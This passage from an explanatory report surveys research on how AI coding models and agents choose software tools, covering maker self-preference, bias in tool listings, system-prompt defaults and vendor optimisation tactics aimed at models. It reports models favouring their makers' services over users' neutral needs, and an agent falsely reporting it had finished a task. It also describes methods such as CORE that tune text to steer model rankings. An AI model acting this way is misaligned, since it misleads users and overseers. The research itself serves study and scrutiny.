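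In scenario s, p(m, s) is the share of the model's code that uses its maker's services, and p(c, s) is the share of the controls' code that uses those same services. The weight w(s) is the fraction of the model's outputs from scenario s. A program that uses both Amazon and Google counts as half for each.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google's services in 47.0% of its code. The three controls used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of theirs, an average of 28.2%. The difference of +18.8 percentage points is the largest in the study for direct generation, where a model writes code in a single reply. The researchers also tested seven of the tied models as coding agents, first in a program called OpenCode and then, as a check, in OpenAI's Agents SDK. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

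| Model | Tied to | Direct generation | Agent (OpenCode) | Agent (Agents SDK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 | +8.1 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 | +22.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft and OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 | +9.5 |
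| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested | not tested |

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant preference for their maker's services in direct generation. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus showed no clear effect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 2 Lite used their makers' services significantly less than the controls did. Two models from the same company can behave in opposite ways, which counts against a simple rule that models promote their makers.

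The estimates also depend heavily on which models serve as controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess is 18.8 points with all three controls, 13.3 with Mistral alone, and 28.1 with Grok alone. The study's margins of error account for variation between prompts and responses, but not for the small number of control models.

Two models tied to other cloud providers used Google's services in their direct code almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite at 44.7% and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small at 41.7%. Gemini's high rate in direct generation is therefore weak evidence of a preference for its maker's services. The agent results are stronger evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 71.4% of the relevant files, while no model from another company exceeded 41.8%.

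### Stronger preferences in agents

Each agent had to build a project with ten files. Four of the files matched the tasks from direct generation, so the researchers could compare the two settings. In OpenCode, all seven models favoured their makers' services, and all but Granite did so significantly more than in direct generation. In the second agent program, the small effects for Alibaba and IBM nearly disappeared or reversed, but the larger effects remained.

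The prompts differed between the two settings. Direct generation used plain instructions, programs with gaps to fill, and instructions with a list of suitable services from several providers, while the agents received only the two kinds of instructions. With plain instructions alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess rose from 30.9 points in direct generation to 39.3 as an agent, a much smaller increase than in the overall figures. But Nova Pro's rose from 4.9 to 51.0 and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 1.0 to 22.8, so differences in the prompts cannot explain the general pattern.

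Listing the alternatives did not reliably reduce models' preference for their makers' services. In direct generation, it turned Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess into a small deficit but made Nova Pro's excess larger. Qwen3 Coder Flash showed no excess for Alibaba until the prompt listed Alibaba's services. One possible reason is that models rarely suggest Alibaba's services when writing ordinary Python, so a tie to the maker can matter only once those services are listed.

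The study does not explain why agents show stronger preferences. Part of the reason may be that the files belong to one project. An agent that uses Google for the first file has a practical reason to use it for the next three, since they can share an account and settings. But this consistency would raise the average only if the agent also chose its maker more often for the first file.

### How far the first choice carries

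Four of the ten files covered tasks that did not depend on the first choice of provider. In the messaging scenario, for example, the first file sent an event to a message queue, and later files summarised results, checked text for unsafe content, translated it and stored records. A developer could use Amazon for the queue and another company for the translation.

Catal and colleagues selected the runs in which the first file used the model maker's services, then measured how much of the later, unrelated work also used them.

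| Model | Runs where the first file used the maker's services | Maker's share of the later files in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 149 of 197 | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 81 of 198 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9 of 198 | 77.8% |
| Nova Pro | 109 of 193 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 of 198 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 of 195 | 51.2% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 7 of 162 | 14.3% |

Catal and colleagues think the preferences shown in these figures could lead to vendor lock-in, where moving to another provider becomes difficult or expensive. The figures for Qwen and Granite are very uncertain because they come from only nine and seven runs, respectively.

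Even the 90.3% does not show that the first choice caused the later ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash might use Google for most of the later tasks whatever the first file contained, because many of them involve translation, and the models in Zhang and colleagues' study used Google for nearly all translation code. There is no comparison with runs that began with another provider. If Google's share of the later files dropped to 40% after a first file that used Amazon, the first choice would probably matter a great deal, whereas a share still near 90% would mean that the model prefers Google throughout.

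Staying with one provider can also be sensible, because the developer gets one bill, one set of passwords and one support contract. But a developer who would have chosen a different provider needs to notice the choice in the first file, before the agent builds the rest around it.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Claude

The results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini depend on treating OpenAI as tied to Microsoft. Catal and colleagues justify this by citing the companies' partnership and the availability of OpenAI's models on Azure. The partnership changed during their research. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft remained its primary cloud partner. A day later, Amazon began offering OpenAI models on its cloud, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Developers had previously needed Azure for most OpenAI services.

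A larger difficulty is that VIBench puts OpenAI's and Microsoft's services in one category, so a program that calls OpenAI to summarise text counts the same as one that stores its files on Azure. OpenAI has a direct interest in the first program but a much weaker one in the second. Separate figures would show whether GPT-5.4 Mini's excess reflects a preference for OpenAI, for Microsoft or for both.

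Claude is not among the 13 models. It would have been hard to assign to one cloud provider, because Anthropic has close ties to both Amazon and Google. Evidence about Claude comes mainly from tests of coding agents. Amplifying, for example, found that Claude Code always recommended Anthropic when asked which company's AI model to build on. *The Quiet Bundling*, which describes experiments with Claude Code and Codex, calls such self-preference natural but warns that people who build agents on a company's model may struggle to keep control of those agents.

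The evidence is mixed for tools that AI companies have bought. Amplifying reports that Claude Code mentioned Statsig, the feature flag service that OpenAI owns, in 28% of its answers, while Codex mentioned it in 41%. Only Codex ever chose it. Claude Code had evidently learned about Statsig, so a complete lack of exposure cannot explain the difference.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced plans to buy Astral, which makes Ruff and uv, two popular tools for Python developers. *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) found that Astral's tools received 75% of the main picks in 630 responses. Claude Code and Codex differed by only 4 percentage points on Ruff and 0.4 on uv, compared with 50 points on Bun, which Anthropic owns. This shows that the two agents can agree on a popular tool regardless of who is buying it. The results are weak evidence about the effect of ownership, however,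 because the models had finished training before the announcement.

### Explanations other than loyalty

Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent or of a particular mechanism inside the models. A company could produce the same results without trying to promote its services. It might train a model on code from its own engineers, who would naturally use the company's cloud, or run post-training tests on machines where only the company's services work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have included good examples of code for its services in Gemini's training data, deliberately or not.

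So training frequency could still be the cause. Subtracting the controls' choices removes much of the effect of a service's general popularity, because the controls learned from much of the same public text, but it leaves the effect of material that only one company has.

Models may also learn a general tendency to protect their makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested this with news stories instead of software. It asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative stories about those companies, and measured whether each company's models were unusually gentle about their own maker, adjusting for some models being kinder in general and some stories being less damaging. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. The paper found no evidence of the effect for Google, Alibaba or Meta.

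Google's results make it less likely that models have a single, general bias towards their makers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest excess for its maker's services in VIBench, but Google's models were no gentler on Google in the news test. The two studies used different versions of Gemini, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, a model can favour its maker's cloud services without defending the company's reputation, which would be expected if the preference came from code in its training data. Finke and Casper also leave open whether companies deliberately trained the protective tendency they found, produced it by accident, or saw it emerge without anything in the training aimed at it. The distinction matters for competition rules, some of which limit how far large companies can favour their own services.

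## How prompts, tool descriptions and search results change the choice

Text in a model's context, such as a list of available tools, a system prompt or a page of documentation, can reinforce or outweigh a preference from training.

The influence is easiest to measure when an agent picks from a written list. Many agents can call APIs, here meaning online services for tasks like translating a sentence or fetching a weather forecast. A marketplace may offer thousands, so a search step usually narrows them to a short list. The model then reads each candidate's name, description and parameters (the inputs the service needs) and picks one.

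### Choosing among interchangeable services

*BiasBusters*, a study from the University of Oxford and Microsoft, tested how models choose among tools that can all do the job. The researchers took APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI and formed ten groups of five, with the APIs in each group serving the same function. They used GPT-4 to find APIs that did not belong, then checked the groups by hand. Each group had 100 requests that all five APIs could handle. The models answered every request five times, with the list rotated so that each API came first once.

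If a model had no preference, each API would get a fifth of the picks. The study measures the distance from that even split:

distance = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of APIs and pᵢ is the share of picks that went to API i. Suppose a model picks five APIs 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times out of 100. An even split would be 20 each, so the differences are 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15. They add up to 80, and half of that is 40 out of 100 picks, a distance of 0.40. This means 40 of the picks would have to go to other APIs to make the split even. The highest possible distance with five APIs is 0.80, when one of them gets every pick.

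The researchers calculated this distance once for the APIs and once for the positions in the list.

| Model | Distance for APIs | Distance for list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

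The paper also averages the two distances into a combined score, which ranges from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek. This average understates the models' preferences. A model that picked the same API every time would score 0.80 for APIs and 0 for positions, so its combined score would be only 0.40.

Most of the models favoured the same APIs, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and ToolLLaMA differing most from the rest. Shared training text could explain this agreement, but so could the descriptions, which every model received. Some of the preferences may also have been reasonable, because APIs in a group have the same function but can differ in speed, accuracy and price.

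### Position in the list

In *BiasBusters*, position mattered most in groups where no API was a clear favourite, which suggests that models use it to break ties. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, created exact ties by giving newer models two tools with identical listings. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both picked the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%.

Being listed first does not always help a tool. In a separate exploratory test with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool in only 21% of trials. GPT-5.4-nano's bias toward the first tool disappeared when only one tool covered the language or region the user needed.

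The order of a list has nothing to do with quality, so shuffling it for each request does little harm. Shuffling removes the advantage of a fixed slot, but the model will still pick by position and so favour a different tool each time.

### Names and descriptions

To find out what else models respond to, *BiasBusters* altered the listings and measured how far the picks moved. Replacing names with random strings had a fairly small and erratic effect, and changing descriptions had a larger one. Scrambling only the description of the most popular API in each group moved 42% of Gemini's picks on average. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs moved 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern, though its picks moved less overall.

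The effect of swapping descriptions varied widely between groups. In one, the two APIs also swapped popularity, while in another hardly anything changed. Models still favored some APIs when the descriptions and parameters were scrambled to remove their meaning, and Gemini's picks moved further from an even split, to about 0.42.

The paper concludes that the strongest influence on choice is how closely a description matches the request, but the correlations behind this claim are weak. The researchers tested seven features of the 50 APIs on three models. Only two of the 21 correlations were statistically significant, and one would be expected by chance. Both involved similarity between the request and the API's description. The scrambling tests are better evidence that descriptions matter. A close match can also mean that the service suits the request, since a service described as a French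 translator is a sensible choice for translating French.

In *BiasBusters*, promotional words showed no significant correlation with picks. Wang tested them more directly by adding praise to the description of one of two otherwise equivalent tools. A phrase such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" raised GPT-5.4-nano's picks by 31 points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 39. Combining four kinds of praise raised them by 44 and 43 points. A checkable fact, such as the forecast's resolution, raised picks no more than the single superlative did. These were two small models choosing between two tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely responded to any single kind of praise in the exploratory tests. Still, the result gives vendors a reason to praise their tools in the descriptions.

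### Training a model further on one service

*BiasBusters* also tested the effect of training data. The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one API, a language-identification service from API Ninjas. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the text as blog notes, how-to guides, release notes and similar documents that repeatedly mentioned the API's name and description.

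Before this training, the model picked the API in 0.6% of trials. The share rose to 12.2% after a third of the text, was the same after two thirds, and reached 12.8% at the end. The model therefore picked the API about 20 times as often after training, but the share levelled off well below the 20% that an even split would give.

This is some of the most direct evidence that exposure in training can cause a preference for a software service, but the experiment covered only one API and one model, and the researchers did not train a second copy on unrelated text for comparison. The API's share started near zero and had little room to fall, so any disturbance to the model might have raised it somewhat. The training text also described what the API does, so the model may have responded to that information as well as to seeing the name more often.

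Changing descriptions had a larger effect than the extra training. It moved 34% to 42% of Gemini's picks in the tests above, while the extra training produced a gain of 12 points. The comparison is rough because the models and groups differed. It also favours descriptions because the model could read about every candidate. A developer who asks "What database should I use?" supplies no list, so the model has to produce the names itself. It may never name a tool that was rare in training, however well that tool is described.

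### Filtering first and then picking at random

The remedy in *BiasBusters* splits a choice that a model normally makes in one step. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and keeps only the APIs that can handle it, and a program then picks one of these at random. With this change, GPT-4.1 mini's distance from an even split fell from 0.34 to 0.11 for APIs and from 0.42 to 0.08 for positions.

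In a test of 1,000 requests with eight candidate APIs each, 99.6% of the APIs the filter kept were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones. When only two candidates were suitable, it left out 23% of them. If it regularly leaves out the same suitable API, the bias comes from the filter instead of the final choice.

Random choice is fair to sellers of equivalent services, who often earn money for each request, but it is a poor rule for users when the services differ in quality. If five transcription services can all handle a recording but one makes half as many errors as the others, a random pick gives the user a worse service four times out of five.

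Repeated random picks could also leave different files in a coding project using different databases. A more sensible rule would be to compare the suitable tools on what matters to the user and pick at random only between those that are nearly equal.

### Cues that should not matter

Models can also pass over the better option when the candidates do differ. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built BiasRecBench, a benchmark in which one option is slightly better than the rest. They attached an irrelevant cue to a weaker option and checked whether the model still chose the best one. The benchmark has 200 cases each on academic papers, shopping and hiring, so it is only indirect evidence about software.

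The paper-review test is the most similar to choosing a library, because one of its cues is a claim of popularity, such as 12,000 GitHub stars. Another cue is an affiliation with a famous institution. The table shows how often each model chose the best paper before and after the researchers added a cue.

| Model | Famous affiliation | Claimed popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% → 57.0% | 90.0% → 78.0% |
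| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% → 60.0% | 92.5% → 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% → 68.0% | 85.0% → 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% → 84.0% | 94.0% → 86.0% |

All four models chose the better paper less often, although the text of both papers was unchanged. The models could already usually identify the better paper without an affiliation or a large number of stars. Outside a test, these may carry some information about quality, so giving them a little weight is not absurd.

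The cues mainly affected close decisions. In the hiring test, an invented endorsement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5% when the best candidate met one more of three criteria than the others. When the best candidate met two more criteria, accuracy was 98.5% without the endorsement and 99.0% with it. List position also had little influence in BiasRecBench, where moving a weaker option to the start or end of the list changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points, compared with the 72-point gap between identical tools in Wang's study.

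Warning a model about such cues sometimes helps. In the shopping test, popularity claims lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.5 points, but by only 8.5 when a system prompt told it to guard against bias. In Wang's exploratory tests, warning five models that some tools were commercial partners made only one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, pick the tool with sales language less often. In the cloud-provider study, general appeals to fairness backfired.

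### Default technologies in system prompts

A company that runs a coding agent can set its default tools directly. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the published system prompt of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In it, Google instructed the model to prefer certain tools when the user had not specified the key technologies. These were React with Bootstrap, a collection of ready-made page styles, for websites, and Express or FastAPI for the server side.

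*feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment* (NTaylorMullen, 2026), a code change that the project accepted in February, later replaced the Bootstrap default with plain CSS, the standard language for styling web pages. The new prompt applied only to preview models from the Gemini 3 family, while older models kept the old one. Two people using the same program could therefore get different styling advice because of an instruction neither of them wrote. Anyone who compared the two generations without reading the prompts might wrongly attribute the difference to training.

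According to Ong, the system prompts of Claude Code and Codex name no frameworks, so the two agents' defaults must come from somewhere else, possibly the working environment. Codex runs in an environment that already includes TypeScript and several Python tools, which makes those tools easier to use than ones it would have to install. Ong has not tested how much this matters. These two prompts also don't show that system prompts are generally neutral, since Gemini CLI's is not.

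Instructions can also make a model's default choice matter more without naming any tool. In a cheat sheet for coding with GPT-5, OpenAI offers a sample prompt that tells the agent not to ask the user to confirm its assumptions, but to choose the most reasonable one, proceed, and document it afterwards. Under this prompt, an agent asked for "an app with a database" picks its default database without checking with the user. The user can learn of the choice from the agent's notes, but only after the agent has built on it.

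Readers cannot tell from a published prompt how often models obey it. The best evidence comes from context files, which are instructions that developers keep in a project for coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four models on 138 tasks from 12 projects that had such files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects that mention uv probably already use it, which may explain part of the difference.

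The files changed the agents' behavior much more than their results. Developer-written files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be due to chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though it could have missed a gain of 10 to 15 points. A line that names a tool can therefore determine which tool the agent uses without measurably improving the result.

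### Documentation and web search

If a tool came out after a model's training data ends, the model can learn about it only from its context. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas. Some changes added a function, some altered one, and others replaced an old function with a new one. They asked 11 models to write an example of the new usage. All the changes came after December 2023, by which time the training data of most of these older models had ended.

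When the models were given only a short description of the change, they at least tried to use the updated function in 75% of answers, and 43% of those answers ran successfully. Adding the full documentation raised the success rate to 66%. Asking the models to reason first or check their own work added about 11 points.

Models can follow their training even when the supplied text contradicts it. In 16% of the cases where a model did not adopt the update, it used the old function, even though the supplied text described the change. In 42%, it left out the required function. Newer models would probably do better, but a newer tool still starts at a disadvantage if models need documentation to use it and can use an older tool from memory.

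The study measures whether a model can use a new function after a prompt names it, not whether documentation leads a model to choose a new tool. Documentation can come too late to affect that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that identifies the libraries a task needs, then searches the web for their official documentation and passes the relevant examples to the model that writes the code. This should reduce errors, but it doesn't help an unfamiliar library that the system did not identify before searching.

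Searching before the choice could have the opposite effect. A query such as "Python libraries for large tables" might turn up Polars, which the model could then consider alongside pandas, but it might also return only old articles that recommend pandas. To measure this, researchers would need to send the same open request with search before the choice, with search after it, and without search, then compare how often the model picks each library.

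### Stating requirements and asking for alternatives

Rewording a request usually doesn't change which tool the model picks, as Ong found with Claude Code. Adding a requirement can be more effective, depending on its type. In Wang's main tests, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini never picked a tool that lacked the required region or language, even when its listing was full of praise. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low, praise raised nano's picks of it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%.

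The worst results came from a request to handle a 300 MB file, where one tool had a limit of 5 MB and the other 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. In the email task, which had 120 recipients, the tools' limits were 3 and 500. Nano picked the wrong tool in none of the trials without praise and 20% with it. This task was easier, perhaps because the numbers were in the same unit and far apart.

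Presenting the limits as separate fields, without sales language, raised nano's correct picks from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from removing the sales language, since nano was already correct in 84% of trials when given ordinary sentences without it. For mini, the fields helped only when Wang also removed the sales language.

Asking for alternatives can also change the model's choice, as it did in the experiments on programming languages and cloud providers. The model then names options other than its default, which it can compare against the stated requirements. For numerical requirements, a developer could also ask the model to give each candidate's limit in the same unit before choosing, although Wang did not test that instruction.

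## How vendors try to become the recommended tool

Text in a model's context can change which tool the model picks. The companies that sell the tools write much of that text, including documentation, product pages and tool descriptions, and they have a financial reason to write it with models in mind.

### What a higher pick rate is worth

A vendor can estimate the value of being picked more often by multiplying four numbers:

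extra revenue = projects started with an agent × change in pick rate × share that become paying customers × revenue per customer

Suppose people use agents to start 200,000 projects a year that need a hosted database, and a vendor raises its pick rate from 10% to 15%, gaining 10,000 projects. If 2% of those become paying customers at $3,000 a year each, the vendor's annual revenue rises by $600,000. All of these inputs are illustrative. The share that pays is probably the easiest to overestimate, because many projects started with an agent are experiments that never need a paid plan. If only 0.5% pay, the gain falls to $150,000.

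The formula counts picks, and a mention is worth less than a pick. A mention may still lead to a sale later. For example, Claude Fable 5 wrote its own cache and named Redis as the replacement. Amplifying calls such cases deferred sales, but it did not check whether any developer later switched.

A company can also profit when an agent picks a tool the company doesn't own. Neon, for example, hosts PostgreSQL databases. Fable 5 named Neon in a third of its database answers, but never as its main recommendation. The model chose PostgreSQL, which is free, and left the choice of host for later.

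### Two routes into an answer

A vendor can try to get into the text that future models learn from, or into the text that current models read as they answer. For training data, Amplifying recommends a lasting presence in code repositories, documentation, examples and discussions. For search, it recommends pages that a model can easily find and compare with the alternatives.

Influencing a model through its training data is slow and uncertain. An AI company has to collect the vendor's pages, keep them when it selects its training data, and release a model trained on them. The vendor usually cannot see whether its pages were included or whether they changed any answers. But any effect could last as long as people use the model, and the same pages may also be used to train the next one.

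The search route is faster and easier to measure. A vendor can edit a page, wait for search engines to pick up the new version, and ask the AI the same questions again. The vendor can then undo the edit if it didn't help. Competitors can copy any edits that work. Nearly all published tests concern this route.

### The first tests of generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing published material so that AI systems cite or recommend it more often. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term and a way to measure success. Their main measure gives a source credit for each sentence that cites it:

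visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position/n)) / total words in the answer

The sum covers the sentences that cite the source, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. Earlier sentences count for more because people are more likely to read them. In an answer of four equally long sentences, a citation in the first counts about 2.1 times as much as one in the last. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that they add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer.

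"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine kinds of edit to web pages, including adding quotations, adding statistics, citing sources, improving fluency, and repeating keywords from the question. For each of 1,000 test questions, a model rewrote one randomly chosen page from the top five Google results, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote an answer from all five.

Without edits, the chosen page had an average visibility of 19.3%, close to the 20% it would get if five pages shared visibility equally. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%, which is the source of the paper's claim of gains of "up to 40%". Repeating keywords, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, lowered visibility to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%.

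Visibility is a poor measure of recommendation because an answer could quote a database vendor's page at length and then advise the reader to use a rival. The measure also does not show whether the edit made the answer worse for the reader. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) presents a later method that keeps the visibility measure but adds a score for how useful the answer is.

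Aggarwal and colleagues also tried optimising all five pages at once. When every page added citations, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose by 115% and the top-ranked page's fell by 30%. They see this as good news for small websites. But because the pages' shares of visibility always add up to 100%, one site's gain has to come from the others.

### Little benefit in a broader test

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar edits on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. Some questions asked for facts or arguments, and others for a recommended product, video game or book. The study measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the edit, rather than counting words.

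The table compares the two studies. The last two columns show results for GPT-4o-mini, where a positive number means an earlier citation.

| Change to the page | Visibility (Aggarwal and colleagues; 19.3% without edits) | Places gained, web questions (Puerto and colleagues) | Places gained, retail products (Puerto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | −0.53 | −0.07 |
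| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Use technical terms | 22.7% | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Sound authoritative | 21.3% | −0.04 | +0.11 |
| Add a summary for models | not tested | +0.10 | +0.36 |
| Move to the best place in the model's list of sources | not tested | +0.87 | +2.77 |

Only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The summary for models did best, but it left 61% of retail products where they were and moved 13% down. Changing a page's position in the list the model received had a much larger effect. So for these models, ordinary search engine optimization, which tries to move a page up the search results, mattered more than any rewriting.

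Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2023 paper to its use of word counts. They add that the earlier scores fall once position is taken into account, but the difference is tiny. Quotations scored 27.8% on word count alone and 27.2% when adjusted for position, both far above the unedited page. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the choice of measure may explain only part of the gap.

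The gains that did appear shrank steadily towards zero, on average, as Puerto and colleagues increased the number of competing pages using the same method from one to all ten. Only one page can be cited first, so they cannot all benefit. A vendor may still feel forced to join in, because its site can lose ground if only its rivals optimise.

### Large gains on live pages

A newer test, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects for one method. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six pages for each brand's product on a public website, with the same specifications and almost the same price. They kept the original text on one page and rewrote each of the others with a different GEO method. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking.

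A method called CORE adds text to a description and keeps revising it based on how a model ranks the result. CORE's version came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected by chance. The next-best version trailed by at least 56 percentage points on all three.

A real vendor should expect less success. The researchers gave the AI systems the pages' addresses, so the pages did not have to compete for a place in search results. The researchers had also tuned CORE on ChatGPT's own rankings, although the advantage carried over to Gemini and Grok. CORE's share on ChatGPT ranged from 74% to 94% depending only on the order of the addresses. Besides the description, all five methods rewrote the customer reviews, which no company could do openly.

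Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the opposite result. It read the same text without web access, put the original first for 45% of brands, and ranked CORE last on average. The lack of web access cannot fully explain this, since four other models that received the text directly put CORE first most often. A vendor whose customers mostly use Claude Code could therefore be recommended less often if it copies the method that works best on ChatGPT.

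Some of the conflict between studies may come from how much each method is allowed to change. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GEO benchmarks permit different edits, from rewording a sentence to inserting instructions for the model. A method can score higher because it is allowed to change more, even if it is no better at choosing changes. CORE could add any text that raised the ranking, while most of the edits in *C-SEO Bench* followed a fixed recipe such as "improve fluency".

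None of these tests included a request for a library, a database or a cloud service. They also give little evidence about an agent that picks a tool from memory without searching.

### Documentation written for models

The most common method among makers of developer tools is to write documentation that models can use easily. *Accept, Accept, Accept*, a guide from the vendor Tavily, advises that documentation should "anticipate the questions an AI will ask". *3 rules for getting AI agents to find, use—and not exploit—your devtool*, from the consultancy Evil Martians, suggests opening a project's front page with the problem it solves, an install command, a code example and a comparison with alternatives.

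Independent evidence shows that documentation helps agents use a tool correctly. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), agents completed more tasks on business software when they had the relevant documentation, and it helped most with features too new for the models to have learned. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the wrong feature of the file-storage service Box and then reported that it had finished the task. The agents could not choose which service to use, so the result is relevant to keeping customers but does not show whether documentation makes agents pick a tool more often.

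The way agents read documentation also limits how much it can influence them. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) gave nine coding agents and six AI assistants the address of a test page and recorded what they requested. Nine of the 15 made a single request and four made two. Only two of the coding agents, Aider and OpenCode, used a full browser that runs a page's scripts before reading it. Many agents may therefore miss essential information if a vendor's site needs scripts to display it or spreads it over several pages. Borysenko used one simple page and one prompt, so agents may explore further during real work.

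### llms.txt files

An llms.txt file is a short index of a website, written for language models. It lists the site's most important pages, with a note on each, so that a model doesn't have to read the whole site. The programmer Jeremy Howard proposed the format in 2024.

Linehan's *We Analyzed 137K Sites* examined 137,210 websites that use analytics from Ahrefs, a seller of search optimization software. In May 2026, 28% of them had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests. None of the 15 tools in Borysenko's test requested the file either, although the test site had one.

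Several companies in the search business have looked for an effect of llms.txt files on AI citations and found none. SE Ranking's *Does LLMs.txt impact your AI visibility and citations?* reports that having the file did not make a site more likely to be cited. The analysis covered about 300,000 sites, according to Search Engine Journal's *LLMs.txt Shows No Clear Effect On AI Citations, Based On 300k Domains*. Search Atlas saw an apparent benefit from well-made files, but it disappeared when the company accounted for more authoritative sites tending to write better ones. Search Engine Land followed ten sites for 90 days before and after they added the file and attributed no traffic gains to it. These firms could profit from selling llms.txt services, which makes their negative results a little more believable.

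In a May guide to AI search, Google (2026) told site owners that its search engine does not use llms.txt files and that they can ignore the files for that purpose. Days later, Google's Chrome team added a check for the file to a website testing tool. According to Linehan, Google's John Mueller said the file is a temporary aid for coding tools that read developer documentation.

The traffic data gives that explanation some support. Few of the files received any requests. Of those requests, AI agents and the services that support them made 10.5%, while the systems that fetch pages for AI search made 1.1%. Agents seem to open the file when a link or a user points them to it, so a developer-tool company may benefit from having one. Evil Martians gives the example of Stripe, whose file steers agents away from outdated commands. This could prevent errors, but nobody has shown that it wins recommendations.

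The positive result for summaries in *C-SEO Bench* doesn't contradict this. Puerto and colleagues modelled their summary on llms.txt but put it at the top of a page the model was already reading. A separate file that no model opens cannot have the same effect.

### Plug-ins, temporary accounts and paid measurement

Some vendors build their products into the agent, for example with a plug-in that lets it search their documentation or operate their service. These plug-ins often use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. For *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati searched the agent's leaked source code and found references to more than 120 companies. They describe these integrations as distribution channels. Some make a vendor's documentation available without the user pasting in an address, and others display the vendor's output more neatly than a competitor's.

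No independent study appears to have measured whether a plug-in raises a tool's pick rate. Comparing developers who have the plug-in with those who don't would be misleading, because people tend to install plug-ins for products they already use. A fair test would assign the plug-in at random to otherwise identical projects.

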